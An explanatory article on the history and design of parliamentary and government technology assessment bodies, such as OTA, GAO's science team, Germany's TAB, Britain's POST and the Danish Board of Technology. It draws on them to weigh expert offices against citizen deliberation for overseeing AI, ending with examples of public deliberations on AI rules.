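# What national technology assessment institutions teach about designing AI oversight

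## What technology assessment is and which bodies have done it

Technology assessment is the organized study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions. It took institutional form in 1972, when the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise its committees. European parliaments set up similar bodies from the 1980s on, and several countries in Asia and Latin America followed. These bodies have studied subjects ranging from missile defense and genetically modified crops to generative AI. Health technology assessment, which judges the value of drugs and medical procedures, developed alongside this work and is now a separate profession.

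### Two definitions

The older definition comes from a U.S. law, *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applied technology. OTA was to look ahead rather than investigate accidents afterward, and to report benefits as well as harms. The Act told it to identify effects, establish cause and effect where possible, look for other methods and programs that would reach the same goal, compare their effects, report to the committees, and name the areas that needed more research. Legislators kept the decision for themselves and wanted the findings as "one factor" in their judgment of a bill.

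European practitioners came to want a broader kind of technology assessment. Van Est, Ganzevles and Nentwich, in *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms*, adopt a 2004 definition by Bütschi and colleagues, who describe it as a "scientific, interactive and communicative process" that aims to help form public and political opinion on the societal side of science and technology. Congress saw an assessment as information for a client, the institution that commissions the work and can act on it. Under the 2004 definition, it is a process meant for the public as much as the legislature. A sound report that ten committee members read and used would satisfy the 1972 law, but a European practitioner might fault it for not reaching the public.

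Parliamentary technology assessment is the branch that has a legislature as client or governor. Most of the bodies below belong to it.

### Assessing, auditing and regulating

In debates about AI, "oversight" covers three activities that governments have usually given to different organizations. Assessors study what a technology does or may do and report what they find. Auditors check whether an organization did what a law, a standard or its own promises required. Regulators give orders and can punish those who disobey.

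Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. Finding out whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen is assessment. Checking whether the company ran the safety tests it promised is an audit. Forbidding the release until the company fixes a fault is regulation. Someone who asks for "AI oversight" may want any or all of these, but the history of technology assessment bears directly only on the first, because most assessment bodies have informed decisions without having the power to stop anything.

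Technology assessment can overlap with auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, announced in *Our New Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team* (2019) that one team would both assess technologies and audit federal science programs. In both roles, GAO can recommend changes but not order them. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, her testimony to senators as GAO's acting head, Williams Brown (2026) reported that GAO had made more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and that federal agencies had carried out about 84 percent of them by August 2025. That is a high rate for advice, but a regulator could have ordered agencies to carry out the rest.

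GAO's science team draws on the same budget as its auditors, so disputes over audits can threaten the team's funding even when it had no part in them. GAO has accused the White House of violating budget laws, and the White House budget office responds that an arm of the legislature has no authority over the administration. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, connects that dispute with the fight over GAO's funding.

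### Three European models and a network

Scholars commonly sort the European bodies into three models. In the committee model, legislators run the assessment themselves and publish the reports under their own names. In the office model, a small expert staff does the research for the legislature. In the interactive model, an institute involves citizens and interest groups in the work and addresses the public as well as parliament.

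France's OPECST, the parliamentary office for evaluating scientific and technological options, is the clearest example of the committee model. The 2017 version of EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes it as having eighteen deputies and eighteen senators, any of whom may write a report, and a council of twenty-four scientists to advise them. Germany's TAB follows the office model. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract with the Bundestag, the national parliament, but may not instruct its staff on the content of their work. A Bundestag committee chooses the topics and approves the final reports, and one member from each party prepares those decisions. The Danish Board of Technology is the best-known example of the interactive model.

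Van Est and colleagues object that the three labels rest too heavily on how close a body stands to parliament, and propose a finer measure. For nine features of each body, including its client, funding, board, staff and reviewers, they assigned percentage shares to parliament, government, science and society. They found four of the eight possible patterns among parliamentary bodies and a fifth in Austria, where science and government shared control. The Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss bodies had no active legislators on their boards, but parliament still shaped them as a client. The percentages are rough, since an institute's own staff helped to score it and the method weights all nine features equally. Even so, a country starting from nothing can design its own mix and need not copy a neighbor's.

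Most of these bodies belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which dates from 1990 and describes its partners' work as "an aid to the democratic control" of innovation. *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, an overview that the member institutions wrote about themselves, counted 14 full and 4 associate members in 2012. EPTA's website now lists 14 full members and 10 associates, though its home page gives a total of 23.

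All the net growth has therefore come from associates, which have no vote. Among full members, Austria, Luxembourg and Spain have joined since 2012, while Italy and Flanders have left and Denmark has become an associate. The associates now include Chile, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, an associate may be outside Europe or lack its own budget and secretariat, so a longer membership list does not mean that more parliaments have a dedicated office.

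### The main bodies

The table lists nine bodies that often come up in arguments about AI. For the European bodies, the information on clients and funders comes from van Est and colleagues, except for the Danish Board's funding before 2012.

| Body | Founded | Client | Funder | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | 1972 | Congress | Congress | Closed since 1995; founding law still on the books |
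| OPECST, France | 1983 | Parliament | Parliament | Active |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Parliament, government, public | State until 2012; mainly project income since | Private foundation, now Democracy X |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Parliament, government, public | Government and science bodies | Active |
| POST, United Kingdom | 1989 | Parliament | Parliament | Active |
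| TAB, Germany | 1990 | Bundestag | Bundestag | Active |
| KISTEP, South Korea | 1999 | Science ministry and a presidential council | Government | Yearly assessments as of 2022 |
| Flemish institute (IST), Belgium | 2000 | Flemish Parliament, public | Parliament, with science and society | Closed since the end of 2012; research moved to VITO |
| GAO science team, United States | 2019 | Congress | Congress | Active; 2027 budget unsettled |

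The German, Dutch, British and American bodies are the easiest to confirm as active. In November 2026 EPTA was listing new German work on AI agents, Dutch work on digital autonomy, a British briefing on quantum computers and digital security, and an American assessment of medical wearables. The latest sign of activity in France is a little older, from May 2025, when OPECST held the network's presidency and hosted the meeting described in TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France*.

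South Korea has two bodies that outsiders easily confuse. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) works for the executive. The National Assembly Futures Institute, the Korean member of EPTA, serves the legislature.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but did not repeal the law, and the U.S. Code still had its *Office of Technology Assessment* section in January 2026. Reviving the office would therefore take money and appointments more than a new statute. Supporters are nonetheless preparing a bipartisan bill, according to *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization.

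The Danish and Flemish bodies both lost their ties to parliament in 2012. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the Danish Board began as a statutory body in 1986, became independent under an act of 1995, became a private foundation after parliament abolished that act, and was renamed Democracy X in 2024. It still specializes in public participation. Its finances look thin. Companydata.dk, drawing on the foundation's annual report, lists 55 employees in 2026 and, for 2025, revenue of 33.7 million kroner, a loss of about 577,000 kroner, and equity of about 863,000, which two more losses of that size would wipe out. In Flanders, according to EPTA, the regional government moved the institute's research and a significant part of its budget to VITO, a technological research organization.

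GAO's science team is productive, but its funding and legal status are insecure. Williams Brown listed 44 technology assessments, finished or under way, since 2019, eight of them with artificial intelligence in the title. Her request for $860 million would still leave GAO with about 10 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. In May the House Appropriations Committee advanced a 25 percent cut, while the draft that Senate Republicans released in November would grant the full request. Heller notes that stopgap funding expires on December 11. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. The science team also has no statute of its own. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would authorize the team and make it a permanent part of GAO, but its drafters were still looking for sponsors in July.

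### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An assessment body's survival does not show whether anyone used its advice. The criteria most often used to judge that come from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who argued that expert advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice answers a question the decision-maker faces and arrives in time to matter. Credible advice rests on evidence and reasoning that experts accept. Legitimate advice comes from a process that people on different sides of the issue regard as fair.

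In a 2003 paper, Cash and his colleagues found that, among credibility, salience and legitimacy, "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others", a line the Federation of American Scientists quotes in its case for a new OTA. Another round of peer review makes a report more credible but may delay it until after the vote. If a committee chair dictates the question, the answer will be salient to the chair, but the opposing party will suspect it. A panel with a seat for every interest group looks fair, but scientists may read its findings as a negotiated compromise.

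In OTA's early years, members of its governing board had their own aides inside the office. This kept the office close to Congress but, by 1977, had led to accusations that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking it over. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels, and trust recovered. In the Federation's account, the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never achieved salience, because too few members of Congress used it. This is one of several explanations for its closure.

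Van Est and colleagues cite a related finding by Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, who studied how parliamentary offices survive. An office that aligns itself with the majority gains influence quickly, but the next majority may punish it. This evidence suggests that offices face a trade-off over time as well as between qualities, because the alignment that makes an office useful now can lead to its closure after an election.

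Cash and his colleagues drew their cases from environment and development policy, so their finding applies to parliaments and AI only by analogy. They also wrote "most efforts", allowing for exceptions, and thought that steady communication and mediation between experts and decision-makers could ease the conflict. The test is more useful for raising questions about a proposed body than for predicting that it must fail somewhere.

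### Four answers for AI

People have drawn four different conclusions from this record about overseeing advanced AI. Some want an expert office inside the legislature, so that lawmakers do not have to rely on ministries or companies to understand the technology. Others favor participatory assessment, in which lay citizens deliberate and report, arguing that the choices involve values on which experts have no special authority. A newer group supports AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models directly. Congress expressly barred OTA from doing this kind of work in its own laboratories. A fourth group disagrees with all three and holds that institutions transfer poorly between countries, because each depends on its country's political culture, meaning its settled ways of making public decisions and deciding whose knowledge counts.

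## The case for an expert office inside the legislature

Few legislators understand the missile shields, gene editing and AI models they vote on. The people who can explain these things mostly work for agencies seeking funding or companies seeking lenient rules. Supporters of an expert office argue that a legislature without its own experts has to take these people at their word, and that advisers who answered only to the legislature would let members check what they are told.

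### Whose experts to believe

*The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research agency, traces the case for an expert office inside Congress to the 1960s, when most of the government's scientific advisers worked for the president. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees depended on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. He said most proposals for new technology came from those agencies, and members needed their own sources to ask sharper questions and propose better alternatives. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reports that many people saw its creation as part of Congress's effort to win back authority from Richard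 Nixon's presidency.

Today's supporters worry at least as much about companies' influence. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, though not all of it concerned AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2023), he and other House members warned that gaps in their colleagues' expertise made it easy for companies to become Congress's advisers.

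In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes AI lobbyists offering ready-made bills to congressional offices. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member who received that draft would need to know whether any test could show such a risk before release, and whether "imminent" would exclude most of the cases that worry researchers. The AI company's staff could answer these questions, but they would have a stake in the outcome.

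None of this shows how often one-sided advice has changed a law, and companies would still lobby a Congress that had its own experts. Supporters claim only that members could compare what companies tell them with the view of advisers who have no financial stake in the decision.

### How OTA made a report

OTA's founding law put a board of six senators and six representatives in charge, with three members from each party in each chamber. The director also sat on the board but had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board set the office's policies, appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. With all twelve members voting, that took seven votes, so neither party could issue a subpoena on its own.

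The chair of any congressional committee could request an OTA study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. This tied the work to committees that could legislate on it, but most members of Congress could not request studies themselves, and critics later complained that OTA served a very narrow constituency.

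The staff then defined the study's scope, usually with help from outside contractors whom they brought in early. Executive agencies had to supply the information that OTA requested. The office had no laboratories of its own, so it relied on existing research and other people's data. It also convened an advisory panel. The Federation of American Scientists credits these panels with much of the trust that OTA earned, because they brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. An industry engineer and an environmental campaigner on the same panel could each point out evidence that a draft had ignored, and neither could easily claim afterward that they had not been consulted.

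Outside experts reviewed the draft before OTA sent the finished report to the committee that requested it. OTA could also publish the report, unless national security law forbade publication or the board chose to withhold it under an exemption in the freedom of information law.

A separate advisory council was supposed to watch over the whole program. Ten of its twelve seats were for prominent members of the public, most of them specialists, and the other two were for the heads of GAO and CRS. The council reviewed OTA's activities and findings when the board asked. It was the weakest part of the design. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill for an OTA, testified in 1977 that Congress had invented the council in a hurry as a channel for public input and had never properly defined its role.

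OTA's reports set out options and the likely consequences of each without recommending one. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University contrasted this with the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the government on science, which usually gather experts to agree on what Congress should do. He argued that many members instead want a trustworthy account of the advantages and drawbacks of each choice so that they can decide for themselves. Listing options also let members on opposite sides of a vote use the same report.

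A full study usually took between eighteen months and two years. In the meantime, the staff produced shorter papers, testified, held workshops and briefed members informally. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 documents of all kinds over the office's life.

The office began in fiscal 1974 with $2 million, or $8.6 million in 2019 dollars. Its budget was $21.3 million in 1995, its last full year, but had peaked in real terms in 1992, at $35.1 million in 2019 dollars. Staff numbers are harder to compare because the government changed how it counted them. OTA reported 42 people in 1974 and 151 in 1977, then between 123 and 143 until 1991. Congress capped the staff at 130 for 1978 and later raised the cap to 143. The reported number jumped to 210 in 1993, probably because it included contractors. At its largest, then, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a changing group of outsiders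 whom its managers considered essential in new fields of science.

### Two European versions

Germany and the United Kingdom still have offices of this kind, but they organized them differently. The Bundestag contracts the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for several years at a time to run TAB, and the institute employs TAB's researchers. Committees and party groups in the Bundestag propose topics, and each party's representatives on the research committee normally choose among them by agreement, which makes it hard for the governing parties to fill the program with their own subjects. TAB then commissions reports from outside specialists, combines them into a study and takes the draft back to the party representatives. The Bundestag publishes the approved study as a parliamentary paper.

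POST, the British office, is part of Parliament and has a permanent staff. A board made up mostly of members of both Houses, with some outside scientists and engineers, chooses the topics. The office is best known for its POSTnotes, public four-page briefings that summarize existing research and make no recommendations. Doctoral students on fellowships of about three months draft many of the briefings under a permanent adviser, and outside experts review them.

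TAB's studies are closer to OTA's in depth than POST's are. TAB's researchers have an employer outside parliament, so no committee chair can threaten their jobs directly, but the Bundestag can decline to renew the contract, and members do not meet the researchers every day. POST is closer to OTA in its position within the legislature. Its advisers are close at hand, and a busy member can read one of their four-page briefings before a debate. A briefing of that length can describe what researchers disagree about, but cannot do much to settle the disagreement.

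TAB's record also weakens the view that thorough offices are always late. Transformer reports that Germany published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT launched. This is only one example, and TAB already had staff who could take it on. That supports having a standing office, since a parliament that has to recruit experts after a technology arrives loses the first months.

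The two European offices, TAB and POST, do a somewhat different job from the one American supporters have in mind. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, while Congress has to write the laws itself. The European offices can therefore concentrate on explaining, but an American office would also get requests to help word bills.

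### Using the agencies Congress already has

Congress could build up GAO instead of creating or reviving an office, and for more than twenty years it has slowly done so. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technology, and GAO chose biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. GAO combined its normal audit methods with two meetings that the National Academies helped convene, with 35 outside experts in all. It published the report in November 2002.

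GAO's technology assessment work stayed small for a long time. In 2004 senators introduced a bill to give GAO legal authority for assessments and $2 million a year, but it did not pass. The House also rejected an amendment that would have added $30 million for an assessment center. Congress provided $2.5 million for 2008, and over the following decade its committees mostly offered encouragement. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year.

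GAO's current science team has become a serious organization in both staff and output. GAO created it in January 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent office. The team started with 49 people, and GAO planned for as many as 140. It now has more than 100, according to Transformer. It has finished or begun 44 assessments, about six a year.

Congress also had CRS hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises on government management, to assess whether that was enough. In October 2019, NAPA reported that Congress had lost much of its capacity to use technical advice. Committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings had fallen by 63 percent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that ended in early 2017. Members' personal offices were spending more time on messages from constituents.

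NAPA recommended strengthening GAO's science team and CRS's quick answers to members. It also recommended a small new office under a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to identify coming issues, coordinate the existing agencies and help committees recruit scientists. It did not assess whether to revive OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, told a House committee that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive it, so he doubted Congress would sustain a new OTA. That is a reasonable inference, but it leaves open whether an independent office would do the work better.

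There is now a draft bill to create the advisor's office, though it still had no sponsor in July. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore jointly appoint the advisor for a renewable five-year term. The advisor and the deputy would come from CRS and GAO's science team, one from each. The office would direct members' questions to the right agency, hold monthly off-the-record briefings with members of both parties, and do research itself only when a question was no other agency's job.

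Supporters of a separate office have two main replies, the first of which concerns the kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates programs already under way, while CRS has to provide quick information on every subject before Congress. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, doubted in 2019 that GAO's culture could adapt to questions of values or to forecasting. Kosar calls the science team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. These are judgments about culture, and none of these critics makes the obvious test of comparing GAO's recent assessments with OTA's reports on similar subjects.

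GAO's political position is the other concern, since the threatened budget cut would hit the science team along with the auditors. A separate office would avoid the auditors' quarrels, but it would be easier to close. A hostile majority could remove its budget line without touching anything else, as happened to OTA in 1995.

### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, joined by fellow Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from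 universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill does not specify a funding amount.

The bill was newly introduced when Will reported on it on November 2, about two months before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Earlier versions failed. The bill-tracking service LegiScan, in *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), lists 51 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors of that year's House bill, which died in committee. LegiScan lists 32 Democrats and no Republicans for the 2022 version, which also died in committee. Four Democrats introduced another in 2023. Obernolte's support makes the new bill barely bipartisan, and the 2019 bill also had a little Republican support, including from Senator Thom Tillis, who backed a companion effort.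 Obernolte's support may matter beyond his single vote, since he also co-wrote a long draft law on frontier AI and so has an evident use for technical advice.

The sponsors of the predecessor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), hoped to correct OTA's faults. The bill would have allowed any member of Congress to request a study, and the office would have tried to do equal numbers of studies for each party. The leaders of both parties in each chamber would have chosen the board together, and once a year any member could have appeared before it to suggest topics. Staff could have used existing research to brief members and help draft bills without waiting for the board's review. Completed studies would have become public automatically. Most of these changes were meant to give more members a reason to use the office.

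In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Casten says that he can judge energy technologies himself but lacks the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives. Electing more scientists, as is commonly suggested, would not fully solve this problem, because an engineer in Congress still votes on many fields outside engineering.

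### Arguments over speed, money and demand

The two-week deadline addresses the most frequent complaint about OTA. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after the decision. But nobody can assemble a panel of people with opposing views, commission research and put a draft through outside review in two weeks. Quick answers would have to come from what the staff already knew, without the steps that made OTA's reports hard to dismiss. The Federation says the office would have a fast channel for urgent questions and carry out longer assessments of lasting ones. That is sensible if the budget covers both. Otherwise the office will put the quick answers first, because members notice a late answer sooner than a study that never began.

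The deadline also strengthens the oldest objection, that the office would duplicate the work of other agencies. When Representative Ron Packard argued for closing OTA in 1995, he granted that it had done a good job but said that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Senators at the time replied that the agencies had different methods and skills. An office that specialized in deep studies could clearly answer Packard's objection, but one that spent most of its time on two-week questions would look much more like CRS.

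Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million to begin rebuilding the office in fiscal 2026, the same amount that the House approved for 2020 but the final law left out. That is less than a third of OTA's last full budget, even before adjusting for inflation. Zach Graves, who co-wrote a 2018 case for reviving OTA, told Transformer that an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million. Congress has restarted a closed agency on a small budget before, but that agency was still small ten years later. Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies make rules, in 1995, revived it with $1.5 million in 2009, and gave it $3.1 million in 2019.

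A small budget would push the office toward borrowed staff, and AI companies pay salaries that Congress cannot match. Scientists on leave from industry could fill the gap, but they would bring back the problem the office is supposed to solve, because they might return to the companies whose products they had assessed. Critics already say that the fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices have too many ties to the industry. A rule that kept people away from their former employers' products would help, but in a field with so few leading companies it might disqualify the most knowledgeable candidates. This does not worry Kosar, who does not expect such an office to attract people at the cutting edge and thinks that staff who know far more than the average legislator would be useful enough.

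The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that Congress may already have more advice than it can use. A 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and said the problem was that it receives more advice than it can absorb. NAPA's staffing figures support this. On this view, another office would only add more reports, and the money would be better spent on committee staff able to read them. The objection is stronger against an office that only publishes than against one that answers members' questions and helps with their bills. The Belfer study itself recommended both a new support body for science and technology and more committee staff, though members who never ask for help would gain nothing from either.

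Another criticism would apply even to a well-funded office that every member used. Richard Sclove, in a 2010 report on OTA for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that the office's neutral manner hid value judgments, since choosing which effects to study and which options to list depended partly on views about what matters. He also complained that OTA, though its panels included organized interest groups, had never developed a way to gather the informed views of lay people. One former staff member called the charge that OTA neglected citizens "outrageous".

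## The case for citizens as assessors

Experts can estimate how many jobs a technology will remove or how many people a reactor accident would kill, but their training gives them no special standing to decide whether jobs matter more than privacy, or whether anyone should study the technology's effect on family life. Supporters of participatory assessment therefore want lay people to help choose which effects to study and to weigh the findings afterward.

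### The values inside expert reports

*Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010) makes the fullest version of this case against OTA. Sclove trained in nuclear engineering and political science. He founded the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public influence over science, and started the first American adaptation of a Danish citizen panel in 1997, so he had a stake in the method he recommended. But he considered OTA's reports rigorous and good value for money, and he wanted citizens to work alongside expert analysts.

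He objected to the criteria OTA used. Its analysts routinely judged a technology by its effects on efficiency, economic growth, health, the environment and national security, goals so widely shared in Washington that people seldom noticed they were making a choice. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a shorter version of the argument published in Issues in Science and Technology, he asked why an assessor should always consider productivity but not parenting, race relations or the power of corporations over their workers. He thought a report without values was impossible, and he wanted assessors to state which values they were using and, where people disagreed, to use several sets.

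Sclove imagined an OTA study of the technologies that changed American suburbs, such as private cars, window screens and home air conditioning, to show what a panel of interest groups could miss. A consumer advocate on the advisory panel would have asked about price and safety, a union official about wages, and an environmentalist about pollution. Nobody would have had a reason to ask whether neighbors would stop talking to one another. A good sociologist might have raised the point, but Sclove argued that adding more experts would not reliably fix the problem, because experts tend to share an education, an income level and an interest in research funding. They also lose some of their authority when a debate moves from technical risk to ethics.

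OTA was cautious because it served a Congress in which either party could turn against it, so the safest goals to use were those both parties accepted. Sclove granted that some of the faults he listed came from choices the office made to survive in a polarized setting. An assessor who declares a set of values is more candid but gives opponents something to attack. Lay people may also need help handling the values in an assessment. Issues in Science and Technology's *Ethics in Technology Assessment* calls assessment "inherently value-laden" when its purpose is to strengthen democratic control, but adds that ethical questions about technology also require expert knowledge.

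Former OTA administrators and staff replied that their advisory panels had been a form of participation. One of them wrote in 2000 that the process was "messy, open, and sufficiently democratic" to find the national interest among competing claims. Sclove answered by citing European practitioners' distinction between stakeholders, who speak for an organized interest, and lay citizens, who do not. OTA consulted stakeholders while its own staff did the analysis. In a fully public assessment, citizens have the central role.

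Feliciano's *Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment* gives a different history, in which Hazel Henderson, who sat on OTA's advisory council from 1974 to 1980, started a program of citizen hearings around the country that became part of every study. Henderson's media company published this account, and it is hard to reconcile with Daddario's testimony in 1977 that Congress had never properly defined the council's role. Even if the hearings were as common as Feliciano says, testifying at a hearing is not the same as deliberating, in which citizens question the experts, argue with one another and write a conclusion.

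### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference, the best-known method for using citizens as assessors, in the late 1980s. As Sclove describes it, the Board first chose a topic that parliament would soon debate and that mixed disputed facts with ethical questions. The topic had to be wider than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The Board then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, a member of a public interest group and one of the Board's project managers.

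The Board recruited the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. Volunteers sent a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for taking part. The Board usually received 100 to 200 replies and chose about 15 people who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it. Panels included homemakers, factory workers and garbage collectors as well as people with degrees.

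The lay panel first met for a weekend with a neutral facilitator. Members discussed a background paper that the Board had commissioned and the steering committee had checked, and they began to write the questions they wanted answered. The Board used those questions to recruit an expert panel of scientists, ethicists, social scientists and representatives of interest groups. On a second weekend the lay panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then prepared short written and spoken answers in plain language.

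The conference took four days in the parliament building, in front of journalists, legislators and members of the public. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day the lay panel cross-examined the experts about gaps and disagreements. The experts then left, and the panel spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report, with secretarial help from the Board but full control of the content. On the last morning the experts could correct plain factual errors but could not comment on the substance. The panel then presented its report at a national press conference.

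The lay panel controlled the questions and the conclusions, but the Board chose the topic, the panelists and the witnesses, and commissioned the first paper the panel read. Anyone copying the method has to ask who will hold the Board's powers.

Agreement mattered less in Danish consensus conferences than the name suggests. The organizers reasoned that a parliament, however divided, has to settle on one policy, so it helps to know whether a varied group of citizens can do the same. Panels often listed points on which they could not agree. They also gave more specific judgments than a vote for or against a technology. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects and that altered animals might displace wild species, but it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields.

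The Board held 24 of these conferences between 1987 and 2005, on subjects such as food irradiation, infertility and electronic surveillance. Organizers in at least 16 other countries, including South Korea, adapted the method.

Some evidence suggests that lay people notice things experts miss. In Boston in 2006, a panel of 15 that included a truck driver and an attorney considered programs that measure industrial chemicals in people's bodies. The panel suggested using the data to encourage companies to develop safer chemicals, an idea that academic researchers later judged new to the field. An older Canadian case provides stronger evidence. In the 1970s the judge Thomas Berger held hearings in 35 northern communities on a proposed gas pipeline and heard from nearly 1,000 Inuit and other Indigenous people. Hunters added to the technical evidence on sea ice and oil spills. Residents also insisted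 that the pipeline would bring further industry, while the experts had tended to treat it as a single project. Berger's inquiry is better evidence for the value of local knowledge than for the Danish method, because his witnesses did not deliberate as a panel.

### The Dutch mix of research and debate

The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands also tries to involve the public, but its researchers remain the main authors. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) traces the institute's move from research in the 1980s to interactive projects in the 1990s and, from 1999, to a greater emphasis on communication. It gives the example of a project on the global trade in human biological material, which produced a book and a television documentary. The institute investigated the subject itself and presented the results to start a public debate, whereas a Danish panel would have heard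 witnesses and written its own verdict.

The two approaches suit different problems. Researchers can spend months finding out how a little-known trade works, which 15 volunteers could not do over a few weekends. A lay panel does better when the main facts are available and people disagree about what to do with them. The Dutch have used both. The panel at a 1993 consensus conference on animal biotechnology reported majority and minority opinions separately, and the organizers called their version a "public debate".

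The institute has more freedom to choose its subjects because it serves a wider set of clients. Sclove notes that both the institute and the Danish Board served several parts of government, set their own agendas and had a duty to stimulate public discussion.

### Citizen deliberations on AI

Polling the public about AI costs much less than convening a panel to deliberate. But polls give only broad indications of how people might judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. People also change their minds when they learn more. In 2008, American universities brought together 74 lay people from six states to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities. At the start, 82 percent expected the benefits to exceed the risks, and by the end 66 percent did.

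In Taiwan, Tang's ministry ran a deliberation on fraudulent advertisements, many of which already used AI-generated images of well-known people. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in small groups and backed rules that would make platforms verify their advertisers and bear liability for losses if they failed to act. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. The government had begun tightening the rules on fraudulent advertising before the panel met, so the deliberation probably strengthened an existing policy more than it created a new one.

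Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a public exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained an experimental model on them. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as good at mathematics and language. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

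The exercise had a traceable effect on a product, which is rare for citizen panels. It resembled the Danish method less than Taiwan's did, since participants voted on short statements without questioning witnesses. The company decided which results to adopt.

Universities have organized deliberations too. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the center, part of the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Forty citizens from French-speaking Switzerland took part. The assembly drew on a survey of 734 residents and produced 20 proposals, which the organizers could publish but had no power to enact.

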